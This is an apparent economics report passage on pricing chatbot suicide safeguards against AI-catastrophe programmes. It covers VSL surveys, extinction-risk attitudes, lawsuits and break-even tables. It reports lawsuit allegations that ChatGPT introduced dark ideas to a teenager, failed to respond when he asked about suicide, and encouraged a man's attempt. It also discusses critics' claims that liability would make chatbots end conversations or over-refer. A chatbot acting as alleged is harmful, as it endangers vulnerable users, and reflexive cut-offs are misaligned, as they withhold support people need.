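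Economists also disagree about how to count concern for others. Someone who wants their neighbours to be better off overall should care about the tax the neighbours pay as well as the safety they get, and adding that concern to the total counts the same benefit twice. But concern specifically for other people's safety, which parents often have for their children, is a separate interest and belongs in the total. Cook and colleagues' referendum question doesn't distinguish these motives, so $25 million per death is best treated as an upper estimate.

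The method also changes who appears to benefit. When researchers count injuries and deaths, more than half the cost of gun assaults falls on Black Americans aged 10 to 44, who make up 6.7% of the population. In the referendum survey, Black and younger respondents were not willing to pay more than others after the researchers adjusted for income and other differences. Willingness to pay gives weight to everyone who is worried and can afford to pay, and the people most at risk from chatbots, such as isolated teenagers, may have little money of their own.

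The median household would pay $364, so most voters would reject a $744 tax. Cost-benefit analysis uses mean willingness to pay because it measures the total benefit, so a programme can pass that test even if most voters would reject it.

### When the size of the cut hardly matters

Doubling the cut in gun violence from 20% to 40% raised the average amount people said they would pay only from $744 to $891. *The value of safety or the value of the good?* (Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues, 2024) reports a Swedish survey that asked 2,667 people what they would pay for measures to protect pedestrians and cyclists. Some respondents read that each measure would cut the risk of a serious accident by 10% and others read 50%, but the difference had no significant effect on what they would pay.

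| Survey | How much larger the bigger benefit was | How much more people would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Gun violence (Cook and colleagues) | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| European air pollution (Desaigues and colleagues) | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| Life expectancy (Hammitt and Tunçel) | 4 times | 1.9 times |
| Swedish road safety (Andersson Järnberg and colleagues) | 5 times | No significant difference |

The Swedish respondents did care how they would get the protection. For the same 50% cut in risk, the average amount they would pay ranged from 7.86 kronor a month (under a dollar) for a private phone app that warns drivers to 18.82 kronor for better lights on bicycles, helmets or clothing. More than half would pay nothing for the private app. Respondents would pay more for the app if the state provided it, but more for lights and anti-slip measures if they bought them privately. The researchers suggest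 that people trust familiar measures and doubt that new technology will work as described. If so, a survey about AI safeguards would be particularly hard to interpret, because a low answer could mean that people place a low value on the lives or that they doubt the safeguard would work.

Weak sensitivity to scope makes it hard to derive a VSL from these answers. Suppose people would pay $300 to cut their risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, and also $300 to cut it by 1 point. The implied VSL is $300,000 in the first case and $30,000 in the second, so a researcher could get almost any figure by choosing the size of the cut. An analyst who applied a value from a survey about tiny risks to a catastrophe programme would overstate what people would pay for it.

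Phaedra Corso, Hammitt and John Graham reported in 2001 that people would pay amounts roughly proportional to the size of the risk reduction when they saw the risks as dots on a page or on a scale marked with familiar hazards, but not when they saw only numbers.

### Hypothetical and real money

When researchers compare survey answers with real payments, they usually find that people say they would pay more than they do. In a 2001 review of such experiments, John List and Craig Gallet found that people overstated their real payments about threefold on average. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) found a median ratio of stated to real payments of only 1.35, though a few experiments showed much larger gaps. Dividing the $97.6 billion for gun violence by 1.35 gives $72 billion, and dividing it by three gives $33 billion, which is less than the estimate from injuries and deaths.

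Those experiments mostly used ordinary goods and donations, because it is hard to sell respondents a guaranteed 1-in-100,000 cut in their risk of death. But for mortality risks, surveys give lower values than wage studies. In a 2006 review, Ikuho Kochi, Bryan Hubbell and Randall Kramer put the average VSL at $2.8 million in contingent valuation surveys and $9.6 million in wage studies. If people exaggerate in surveys, the true gap is even wider, though publication bias probably inflates the wage figure.

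Researchers have tried to make respondents more honest. Andersson Järnberg and colleagues reminded people that respondents often overestimate how much they would pay. Hammitt and Tunçel asked half their sample to promise to tell the truth, which made no significant difference to their answers. That could mean that people were already honest, or that a promise doesn't help someone who has never thought about the question.

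### Dreaded deaths and deaths that come together

A chatbot death and a catastrophe both differ from a fall at work in ways that might change the value of preventing them. One possible difference is dread, but the evidence on it conflicts and mostly concerns cancer. Viscusi, Joel Huber and Jason Bell estimated in 2014 that Americans value avoiding a case of cancer about 21% more than avoiding a sudden death. Sara Olofsson and colleagues found in 2019 that the value in Sweden was roughly twice as high for cancer as for road deaths. Hammitt and Kevin Haninger, in a 2010 survey about pesticides in food, found no difference between cancer and other fatal diseases.

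The Swedish result may reflect a low value placed on road deaths more than a high value placed on cancer deaths, perhaps because people feel in control when they drive. Olofsson and colleagues also found a 73% premium for sudden cardiac arrest, which is quick and involves much less dread. Among regulators, Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated preventing a cancer death as worth twice as much as preventing a road death, while the EPA leaves such adjustments out of its main estimates.

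Some safety rules are based on the assumption that people especially dislike many deaths at once. Dutch guidelines on industrial hazards require an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. Surveys give this assumption little support. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes found in 1995 that people valued safety on the London Underground about 50% more than safety on the roads, but placed no extra value on preventing deaths in one large accident. In 2010, Christoph Rheinberger asked ordinary people and hazard experts to choose between risks of 1 to 100 deaths, and neither group was especially averse to the larger accidents. Viscusi (2009) found that Americans valued preventing terrorism deaths about as much as preventing traffic deaths, and about twice as much as preventing natural disaster deaths.

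So the case for a premium is stronger for involuntary deaths, or deaths that somebody causes, than for large numbers of deaths. A 50% premium would raise the benefit-cost ratio of Shulman and Thornley's catastrophe programme from about 1.6 to 2.4. But the surveys cover accidents that kill at most hundreds of people, and a catastrophe that kills billions might seem different in kind.

### How bad people think extinction would be

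*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to test how people judge human extinction. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which step was worse, from none to 80% or from 80% to 100%. The first step involves four times as many deaths, so someone who only counts deaths will choose it, while someone who thinks that losing humanity's future matters most will choose the step to extinction.

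Most people chose the step from none to 80%. Only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans thought that the step to extinction was worse, but the researchers could raise these figures by changing the question:

| Version of the question | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
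| People die, with a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and survivors' descendants would have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

The majority answer to the plain question fits cost-benefit analysis well, since applying a VSL also means counting deaths and placing no value on people who would have been born later. Schubert and colleagues think people neglect the long term because they focus on the victims. The effect of the reminder supports their explanation, but it changed the minds of only half the British participants and fewer of the Americans. The final version makes the strong assumption that the future has no war, crime or depression, whereas participants in another of their studies expected the future to be roughly as good as the present.

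In that other study, 183 Americans also rated preventing extinction, on average, as more important to fund than education, health care or social security. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants wanted much more spending on preventing extinction, but saw it as one of several important issues. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and thought the chance would have to be around 30% for prevention to become the top priority. Arguments did little to change participants' minds.

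Taken literally and spread evenly over the rest of the century, a 5% chance is about 1 in 1,500 a year, roughly eleven times the US gun homicide rate that Cook and colleagues give. At a VSL of $10 million, removing that risk would be worth about $6,700 a year to each person. Few voters would pay that much in tax, which suggests either that people don't apply a VSL to risks of this kind or that many of them use "5%" to mean "unlikely".

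### Present harms and catastrophe in surveys about AI

Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes three experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms or about its benefits. They were much more concerned about present problems such as bias and job losses than about catastrophe, although a count of expected deaths might suggest the opposite. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms.

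This is good evidence that people can worry about both risks at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it doesn't settle how governments divide their money and attention between them. Participants also gave up nothing by expressing concern. Most of the present harms in the experiments were not deaths, so a VSL would miss much of what people were worried about.

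Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to measuring a trade-off. In December 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants chose between imaginary sets of rules for AI that varied in three ways: whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. Putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a set of rules, about four times the effect of either other feature. The preference for safety was weakest in China, where it was not statistically significant.

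The experiment cannot show how much people would pay for safety because none of the options included a cost. Willingness to pay is calculated by dividing the weight people give a feature by the weight they give to cost. "Safety" also covered the workplace, policing and warfare, and Lundgren and Tallberg did not specify a number of deaths or a probability for it.

The topic that moves people most may not be the one with the greatest expected harm. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children were the most likely to mobilise them, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to build public support for AI regulation, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work. A survey of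 what people would pay for safety would probably show the same pattern, with people willing to pay more to protect children than to prevent extinction, even if extinction risk accounted for more expected deaths.

### A survey that nobody appears to have run

No published survey appears to have asked people how much they would pay for a stated cut in their risk of dying because of AI. Economists have calculated figures instead. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones multiplies a 1% risk of death by the official value of a statistical life, about $10 million, to get $100,000 per person to avoid that risk. In the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a hypothetical planner would give up 70% or more of a year's consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

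The closest survey asked people whether they would delay AI, not how much they would spend. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 80% of 933 Australians would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a 50-year delay. Nobody knows what such a delay would cost, so the answers can't be converted into a price. Half the sample also refused to accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. For somebody with 50 years left, a 1% risk of death reduces life expectancy by half a year, so these people were either giving enormous weight to other people's lives and the future or rejecting the idea of such a trade.

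Other economists have shown that people can put a price on a risk to a whole society. In *How Costly Are Business Cycle Volatility and Inflation?*, Georgarakos, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed households in 13 countries, who on average would give up about 6% of their lifetime consumption to eliminate the ups and downs of the economy. That is far more than traditional estimates based on models. The gap is a reason for caution about relying on values calculated from models for AI catastrophe, although it could also reflect the exaggeration common in surveys.

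A useful survey on AI catastrophe would use a referendum like Cook and colleagues', because nobody can buy private protection from a global catastrophe. Respondents would read that a programme would cost them a stated annual tax and lower the chance of an AI disaster over the next decade from, say, 1.0% to 0.9%. The survey would need to tell them how many people the disaster would kill and whether humanity would recover, since this information changes Schubert and colleagues' results so much. Other respondents would see a larger cut in risk, as a scope test, and everyone would see the risks as both dots and numbers. The researchers would also have to ask whether people believed the figures and thought the programme would work.

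The survey answers can be judged against the payment that a VSL implies. Shulman and Thornley's programme would reduce each American's risk of death over the decade by about 0.055 percentage points, so somebody with a VSL of $10 million should be willing to pay about $5,500 for it, or $550 a year. Answers far below $550 a year would mean that the official VSL overstates what people would pay to prevent a catastrophe, and answers far above it would mean that the VSL leaves something out.

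Including chatbot safeguards in the same survey would directly test whether people want one price for both, but the scales are hard to match. A safeguard that prevents 100 deaths a year avoids as many expected American deaths as cutting the chance of catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 180,000, and few people can picture a probability that small. The researchers would do better to describe both programmes by how many deaths each is expected to prevent, and then tell respondents that the catastrophe programme would most likely prevent none.

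### What people would want for giving up chatbots

Surveys give a much better idea of the cost of restricting chatbots. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American adults who use tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude whether they would give up all of them for a month in return for a sum between $1 and $500. The survey had about 1,500 respondents in July 2025 and about 1,900 in March 2026.

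| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average compensation for one month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median compensation for one month | About $3 | About $11 |
| Adult users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total value to users per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Half of users would accept about $11 to give up the tools for a month, while 12% refused even $500. Because Brynjolfsson and colleagues capped every answer at $500, the true average is probably higher. However, the offers were hypothetical. The yearly total also assumes that people would want twelve times as much to give up AI for a year as for a month. They might want more, for example if they have reorganised their work around it.

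These figures measure how much money people would accept to give something up, while the safety surveys measure how much they would pay to gain something. People usually ask for much more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it, and economists don't fully understand why. Comparing the $172 billion with willingness to pay for safety therefore biases the analysis against regulation. It would be fairer to ask parents how much compensation they would want for a chatbot without safeguards, though many would probably refuse.

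Because the total is so large, whether a safeguard is worthwhile depends heavily on how it affects ordinary users. If it made chatbots 1% less valuable to everyone, it would cost users about $1.7 billion a year, and at HHS's VSL of $14.1 million it would have to prevent about 120 deaths a year to break even. If it made them 0.01% less valuable, preventing two deaths would be enough. Most users never discuss self-harm with a chatbot, so the smaller loss seems more likely for a safeguard that works only in those conversations. A ban on chatbots for under-18s would impose a different loss, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not measure because they surveyed only adults.

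## Chatbot self-harm: the evidence and the value of preventing it

Nobody knows how many suicides chatbots have contributed to or prevented. Families have sued, companies have counted worrying conversations, and researchers have asked users whether chatbots helped them, but none of this evidence shows how many deaths a chatbot safeguard would avert. A regulator needs that number to compare one with a programme to prevent catastrophe. The regulator also has to decide whether the value of a statistical life (VSL) can apply to someone who wants to die.

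### What the lawsuits establish

OpenAI faces 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas he had not asked about. They also allege that when he asked whether he should kill himself, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Other suits concern people who survived. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

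Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that Florida had sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. A state could prove this without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

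The best evidence in these cases is the transcripts, which record what a chatbot wrote to someone in danger and whether the company's safeguards worked. They cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot. The California man already had bipolar disorder, and a court may have to decide how much the illness contributed to what followed.

Counting lawsuits doesn't give even a rough total. Some families never see the conversations, and the Habibs say they waited three months for information while Lebanese investigators examined their son's devices. Lawyers also choose the strongest cases. And many ChatGPT users would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect on them. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year, and ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our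 mental health-related work* (2026). If those users faced the world's average risk, about 80,000 of them would die by suicide in a year, or more than 1,500 a week.

### Counts of users in distress

The most widely quoted figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), where the company estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million weekly users, that would be about 1.35 million people. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate, and it warned that this one could change significantly as its methods improve.

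The software that flags these conversations makes mistakes, and when the thing it looks for is rare, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 in every 100,000 users are planning suicide, and that the software catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It then flags about 100 people by mistake, so more than half of the roughly 190 flagged users are not planning suicide. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepts some false alarms to miss fewer people.

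Most of the distress among ChatGPT users probably has other causes, so even a perfect count of users in distress would not show how many people ChatGPT had harmed. In a US government survey for 2023, about 5% of adults said they had seriously thought about suicide in the past year, and 1.4% had made a plan. About 1.5 million adults attempted suicide that year and about 49,000 Americans of all ages died by it, or roughly one death for every 30 attempts. A chatbot could therefore push many people towards an attempt while raising the number of deaths only slightly.

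In OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous version. The company estimates that unsatisfactory responses in real conversations fell by 65%. These results are good evidence that safeguards can improve, but weaker evidence of how many people the improvements protected, because clinicians grading the responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time and OpenAI did not report what happened to the users afterwards. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.35 million users would not give the number of failures, because OpenAI chose the test conversations to be hard.

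### Users who say a chatbot helped

The evidence that chatbots save lives is no stronger. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) studied 1,006 students who used Replika, a chatbot that many users treat as a friend or confidant. Thirty of the students said it had helped them avoid suicide. Omary and Huddleston (2026) point out in *What If AI Chatbots Are Saving Lives?* that the students volunteered this, so a leading question is less likely to have produced the answer.

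These students know things about their own crises that no outsider does. But the sample leaves out the people Replika failed most badly, since anyone who died could not answer and anyone it upset had probably stopped using it. The study also had no comparison group. Treating 30 in 1,000 as a rate of lives saved would imply, absurdly, that ChatGPT had saved 27 million of its 900 million users, more than 35 times the number of people who die by suicide worldwide in a year. If all 30 students would otherwise have made an attempt, the US ratio of deaths to attempts suggests that Replika prevented about one death.

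Other surveys ask about mental health help in general. Miers and Yeh's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* cites a survey of people aged 12 to 21 in which 13% had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and more than 92% of those found it helpful. That is a strong result, but the advice could have been about exam stress or a break-up rather than self-harm.

Omary and Huddleston also argue from national statistics. The US suicide rate began climbing around 2000, long before chatbots, and levelled off after 2018 as generative AI spread. If chatbots were an important cause, they argue, the rate should have risen as chatbot use grew. This is evidence against a very large effect. But US suicides fell by about 1,500 in 2020 and rose by about 2,200 in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a few hundred deaths caused or prevented by chatbots would be indistinguishable from ordinary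 variation.

A regulator needs to know a difference:

net deaths caused = deaths among chatbot users − deaths among the same people if they had not used chatbots

A few of the suicides that chatbots cause are known from lawsuits, but nobody can observe the suicides they prevent. Chatbots could prevent more suicides than they cause.

Even a worthwhile safeguard would be hard to detect in suicide statistics. About 1,950 Americans aged 14 to 18 died by suicide in 2021. A count of that size typically varies by about 44 a year in either direction by chance alone (the square root of 1,950), so a law that prevented ten of those deaths would not be visible in the national figures. Comparing states that adopt laws in different years has the same problem, with smaller counts. Researchers would learn more if a company introduced a new safeguard to randomly chosen users first and then asked all users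 about suicide attempts, which are far more common than deaths.

### Detection laws and their critics

State legislators have acted without waiting for such evidence. In *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, a Future of Privacy Forum article, Hanson counts nearly a dozen US states that now require operators of "companion chatbots" to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to help such as the 988 crisis line. State attorneys general usually enforce these laws, and individuals can also sue in several states, including California and Washington. None of the laws sets a threshold at which a chatbot must end a conversation.

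Several of the laws require "evidence-based methods" of detection, but Hanson knows of no scalable and highly accurate method for predicting self-harm outside clinical settings. Chatbots usually recognise an explicit statement of intent but are much less reliable when the signs are passive. In one test, a chatbot treated a remark about wondering about death lately as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Most of the laws require companies to report referral figures, but missed cases distort these figures, so legislators may not be able to tell from them whether a safeguard works. The Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, which draws on a March 2026 workshop with companies and clinicians, also rates any assessment's ability to predict real-world self-harm as low.

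Detection also requires sensitive data. A company has to analyse a user's conversations closely, and keep some of them, to judge the user's state of mind, but a Washington state privacy law heavily restricts the use of health information that a company infers about someone. A Vermont measure lets people withdraw consent for the use of their data. If people with mental health problems withdraw it most often, developers will have the least data on the users they most need to recognise.

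The argument for treating chatbots like other consumer products starts with the fact that parents cannot test how a chatbot will respond to a child in a crisis months later. "We were not worried," Mathias Habib's father said of his son's use of ChatGPT. A company that pays nothing when a user dies also has too little incentive to spend money on preventing deaths. Product liability strengthens that incentive, because a maker can owe damages for a defective design even if it was not careless. In the San Francisco cases, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside those rules. The families reply that OpenAI's choice to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety is a design defect.

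American courts often judge a design by whether a safer alternative would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, which is close to a cost-benefit test. But damages for a death usually depend on what the family lost, and are typically much less than a VSL. A company that spends only enough to avoid paying damages may therefore spend less on safety than a regulator would want.

Miers and Yeh think holding chatbot developers liable would leave users worse off. Nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek help, and some will tell a chatbot what they would not tell a person. If companies can be sued over any conversation later linked to a death, Miers and Yeh expect them to direct users to a crisis line at the first mention of distress or end the conversation. Either response can deepen a person's shame and stop them from talking. Miers and Yeh suggest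 considering a liability shield for developers, like the one that protects websites from lawsuits over what users post, to encourage investment in better detection.

Omary and Huddleston make a similar case against the GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee has advanced. The bill would require everyone to verify their age before using a chatbot, bar under-18s from companion chatbots, and impose penalties of $100,000 per violation. The two argue that a chatbot may be the most reliable support available to a teenager who cannot afford therapy or cannot safely tell their family.

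The warning about blunt responses is plausible, and established suicide-prevention training also teaches people to build trust before offering a referral. The prediction that liability will stop companies improving their safeguards is weaker. When OpenAI reported its improvements in October 2025, a family had already sued it over a teenager's suicide, and it has added further protections as the lawsuits have multiplied. One company's record isn't conclusive, but it is evidence against the prediction. The state laws require companies to have a protocol for responding, which they can do without cutting anyone off. The case against an outright ban is stronger, since a ban would end every supportive conversation to prevent a number of deaths that nobody can estimate. Omary and Huddleston's suggestion that there may be dozens of unseen good outcomes for every suicide is also a guess.

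### Can a VSL apply to suicide?

Using a VSL assumes that people want to reduce their own risk of death. Someone in a suicidal crisis might pay nothing for that, and might resent a safeguard that interferes. If we measured value strictly by willingness to pay, the safeguard would then have no value for the people it is meant to protect.

The best reason to reject that conclusion is that the wish to die usually passes. In a 2002 review of studies of people who had gone to hospital after harming themselves, David Owens and colleagues found that about 2% died by suicide within a year and about 7% after nine years or more. Those rates are far above the general population's, but more than nine in ten did not die by suicide, and most of them presumably came to value protection they might have refused during the crisis.

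An analyst can therefore ask what a person would pay, when well, for protection against a future crisis. Some people already arrange such protection. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that lets adults name a friend or relative whom the company may notify if its systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. Signing up shows that a person wants protection, but it gives little indication of how much they value it, because the feature is free. A survey of people who have recovered from a crisis could estimate that value. Their answers would be better evidence than those of people who have never been at risk, although the survey would miss everyone who did not recover.

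Considered preferences won't always favour the safeguard. An adult with a terminal illness may want to die after months of calm reflection, and several countries and US states allow doctors to help in such cases. That person would not have paid to prevent their death. An analyst who relies on considered preferences should therefore not count preventing such deaths as a benefit, even if a chatbot can't tell these cases apart from others.

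Economists usually value children's lives by asking what parents would pay to protect them. None of the four surveys behind the Consumer Product Safety Commission's withdrawn $26 million value for a child covered suicide. Parents might pay more to prevent a suicide than a death from disease because of the guilt that often follows, or they might pay less because they cannot imagine their own child at risk. British parents don't take every available precaution. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Online Safety Act enactment impact assessment* (2024) reports that 91% know about content filters and 73% use them. Parents' interests can also differ from the child's. A parent might pay a lot for software that reports every troubling conversation, while a teenager who is afraid of that parent would be safer without it.

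Officials can avoid these difficulties by assigning the same monetary value to preventing any expected death, whatever its cause. They then need not judge the state of mind of the people they protect, and they can compare a chatbot safeguard directly with a catastrophe programme. This weakens the link between the value and people's willingness to pay, as EPA's single figure already does. Most parents want a teenager's death prevented, and so, on reflection, do teenagers who recover. The ordinary VSL is therefore a reasonable default for teenagers, though it fits worst for adults with a settled wish to die.

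### How researchers and governments have priced suicide

American estimates of the cost of suicide differ mainly in what they count. In 2016, Donald Shepard and colleagues put the average cost of a suicide at about $1.3 million, nearly all of it lost earnings and other lost output. Cora Peterson and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) instead used a VSL and estimated that suicide cost the country about $484 billion a year between 2015 and 2020, or roughly $10 million a death. The gap is about as large as in the 1982 dispute over workplace safety and has the same cause.

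In Britain, the charity Samaritans worked with David McDaid of the London School of Economics on a similar estimate. Samaritans' *The economic cost of suicide in the UK* estimates that suicides in 2022 cost at least £9.58 billion, an average of £1.46 million each. Samaritans' *Here's why suicide prevention is a worthwhile investment* puts the cost of a suicide between the ages of 30 and 34 at £1.75 million. According to Harmless' *The Economic Cost of Suicide*, the costs include lost years of employment and spending by health services, police and coroners.

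The British government did not put a money value on suicide when it assessed the Online Safety Act, which requires online platforms to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that the Act would cost £2.97 billion over ten years, and it valued seven other harms, including fraud, cyberstalking and cyberbullying. It concluded that the Act would break even if it reduced those harms by an average of 1.3%. Cyberstalking makes up about 85% of the total value of the harms in the department's tables, so the result depends mostly on a harm with little connection to chatbots and suicide.

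In the assessment, the department valued self-harm by the cost of hospital treatment. It estimated that about 228,000 children a year harm themselves because of cyberbullying and assumed that 1% of them need hospital treatment at £838 each, which gives a cost of about £1.9 million a year. It left this cost out of the total because the evidence was so limited.

For depression caused by cyberbullying, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology used a much fuller method:

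cost per bullied child = chance of depression × loss of quality of life × length of episode in years × value of a healthy year = 0.37 × 0.145 × 0.167 × £71,385 = £640

A single depressive episode therefore costs £1,728. Had the department applied that value to each of the 228,000 children who harm themselves, the total would have been about £394 million a year, some 200 times the hospital bill. Part of that would count the same suffering twice, because many of those children are also depressed, but the hospital bill is still clearly a small part of the harm. The same document puts the cost of a homicide, including police and court costs, at £4.0 million, nearly three times the Samaritans average for a suicide.

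Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, has a legal duty to assess the impact of its codes of practice. The Molly Rose Foundation (2025), a suicide prevention charity, complained that Ofcom had not assessed the likely effects of its code for protecting children and had no targets for reducing harm. Ofcom's *Evaluating the Wellbeing Impacts of the Online Safety Act* (2024) describes commissioned advice on whether wellbeing surveys could measure the effects of its rules. The advisers favoured using the surveys alongside other measures, but said Ofcom would probably have to collect new data.

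### Harm that does not kill

A VSL counts only deaths, so it leaves out the benefit of preventing an attempt that someone would have survived. QALYs can include this nonfatal harm, using the same steps as the British formula for depression. A loss of 0.145 in quality of life for two months is about 0.024 QALYs, or nine days of healthy life. That is worth about $2,400 at $100,000 per QALY and about $17,600 at HHS's $726,000. If a safeguard cost $100 million a year and prevented nothing else, it would have to prevent about 41,000 such episodes a year at the lower value, or 5,700 at the higher one, for its benefits to equal its cost.

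Lasting injuries matter far more. Suppose an attempt leaves a 16-year-old with an injury that reduces their quality of life by 0.3 for the remaining 60 years. Discounted at 3%, the loss is 8.3 QALYs, as much as about 340 of the short depressive episodes. An analyst therefore needs to know both how many attempts a safeguard prevented and how many of those would have caused permanent harm. CDC's estimates suggest that deaths make up most of the total cost, with non-fatal self-harm accounting for about $26 billion a year and suicide for $484 billion.

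Chatbots may also cause or relieve harm that never leads to self-harm. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 900 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 630,000 people. Safeguards aimed at suicide might help some of them, but nobody has measured how much quality of life they lose or how much of that loss the chatbot causes.

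### A safeguard that costs $100 million a year

Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and protects 16-year-olds who each have 60 years left. Both figures are invented. At a 3% discount rate, 60 years count as 27.7 life years, so averting one death is worth $16.6 million at $600,000 per life year. The table gives the number of deaths the safeguard must avert each year to break even, with British values converted at $1.33 to the pound.

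| Price used | Value of averting one death | Deaths to avert each year |
|---|---|---|
| $26 million VSL (withdrawn US value for a child) | $26 million | About 4 |
| $600,000 per life year | $16.6 million | About 6 |
| $14.1 million VSL (HHS) | $14.1 million | About 7 |
| $10 million VSL | $10 million | 10 |
| $100,000 per QALY | $2.8 million | About 36 |
| £71,385 per life year (UK government) | $2.6 million | About 38 |
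| £1.46 million per suicide (Samaritans) | $1.9 million | About 51 |

The highest estimate is about 13 times the lowest for the same safeguard and teenagers. Much of the difference comes from the usual gap between VSLs and health-budget prices. The VSL figures suit this case better because a company would be paying.

All these numbers are small next to the roughly 1,950 suicides a year among Americans aged 14 to 18. Ten deaths are about one in 195, and 36 are about one in 54. But a safeguard can reach only the teenagers who give some sign to a chatbot. If a tenth of those who die had done so (another invented figure), about 195 deaths would be within reach, and the safeguard would have to prevent 5% of them at a $10 million VSL or 18% at $100,000 per QALY. Preventing 5% seems achievable for a good system, while 18% would be ambitious for one that mostly detects distress and refers people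 elsewhere. The choice between these valuations could therefore decide whether the safeguard passes a cost-benefit test, even if everyone agreed about how well it works.

Several corrections raise the break-even figures. The deaths in the table are net, so a safeguard that saved 30 teenagers but led to the deaths of 20 others by driving them away from helpful conversations would count as saving ten. Some of the people it saves will later die by suicide. If 7% did so soon afterwards, the break-even figure at $100,000 per QALY would rise from 36 to about 39. Any loss of usefulness to ordinary users would add to the $100 million cost.

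Using QALYs can also make saving a depressed teenager count for less than saving a healthy one. People who have been suicidal often live with depression, and scoring their remaining years at 0.8 instead of 1 would raise the break-even figure from 36 to 45. An agency that wants to treat all deaths equally can count every year saved at full weight and use quality scores only for nonfatal harm.

Other ways of preventing suicide may be much cheaper. Mental Health Innovations, which runs the British crisis text line Shout, estimates that the service prevented 126 suicides in its first three years and needs to prevent only three a year to cover its costs. The charity values each death at £2 million, so the line costs about £6 million a year, or roughly £140,000 per suicide prevented by its estimate. At that rate, $100 million would prevent more than 500 deaths. The charity evaluated its own service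 and, as with the Replika study, nobody can observe what users would have done without it. But even if the charity overstated its success tenfold, the text line would still prevent more deaths per dollar than a safeguard that only broke even at a $10 million VSL.

Chatbot safeguards also depend on such services, because a referral helps only if somebody answers. Shout costs about £10 per conversation, so 100,000 extra conversations a year would cost about £1 million. That is small compared with the cost of the safeguard, but the charity would have to cover it unless the chatbot companies paid.

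## Expert estimates of catastrophic AI risk

A VSL helps only an official who knows roughly how many deaths a programme would avoid. For a catastrophe, that number depends on two probabilities:

expected deaths avoided = deaths if the catastrophe happens × (probability without the programme − probability with the programme)

An AI catastrophe has never happened, so nobody can calculate its probability from past cases, as insurers do for house fires. Researchers rely on judgement instead. They survey AI experts, hold forecasting tournaments and collect the views of prominent individuals, and some want insurers to work through hypothetical disasters. Most of these exercises estimate how large the risk is. Very few estimate how much a programme would reduce it, although the programme's benefit depends on that reduction.

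### Surveys of AI researchers

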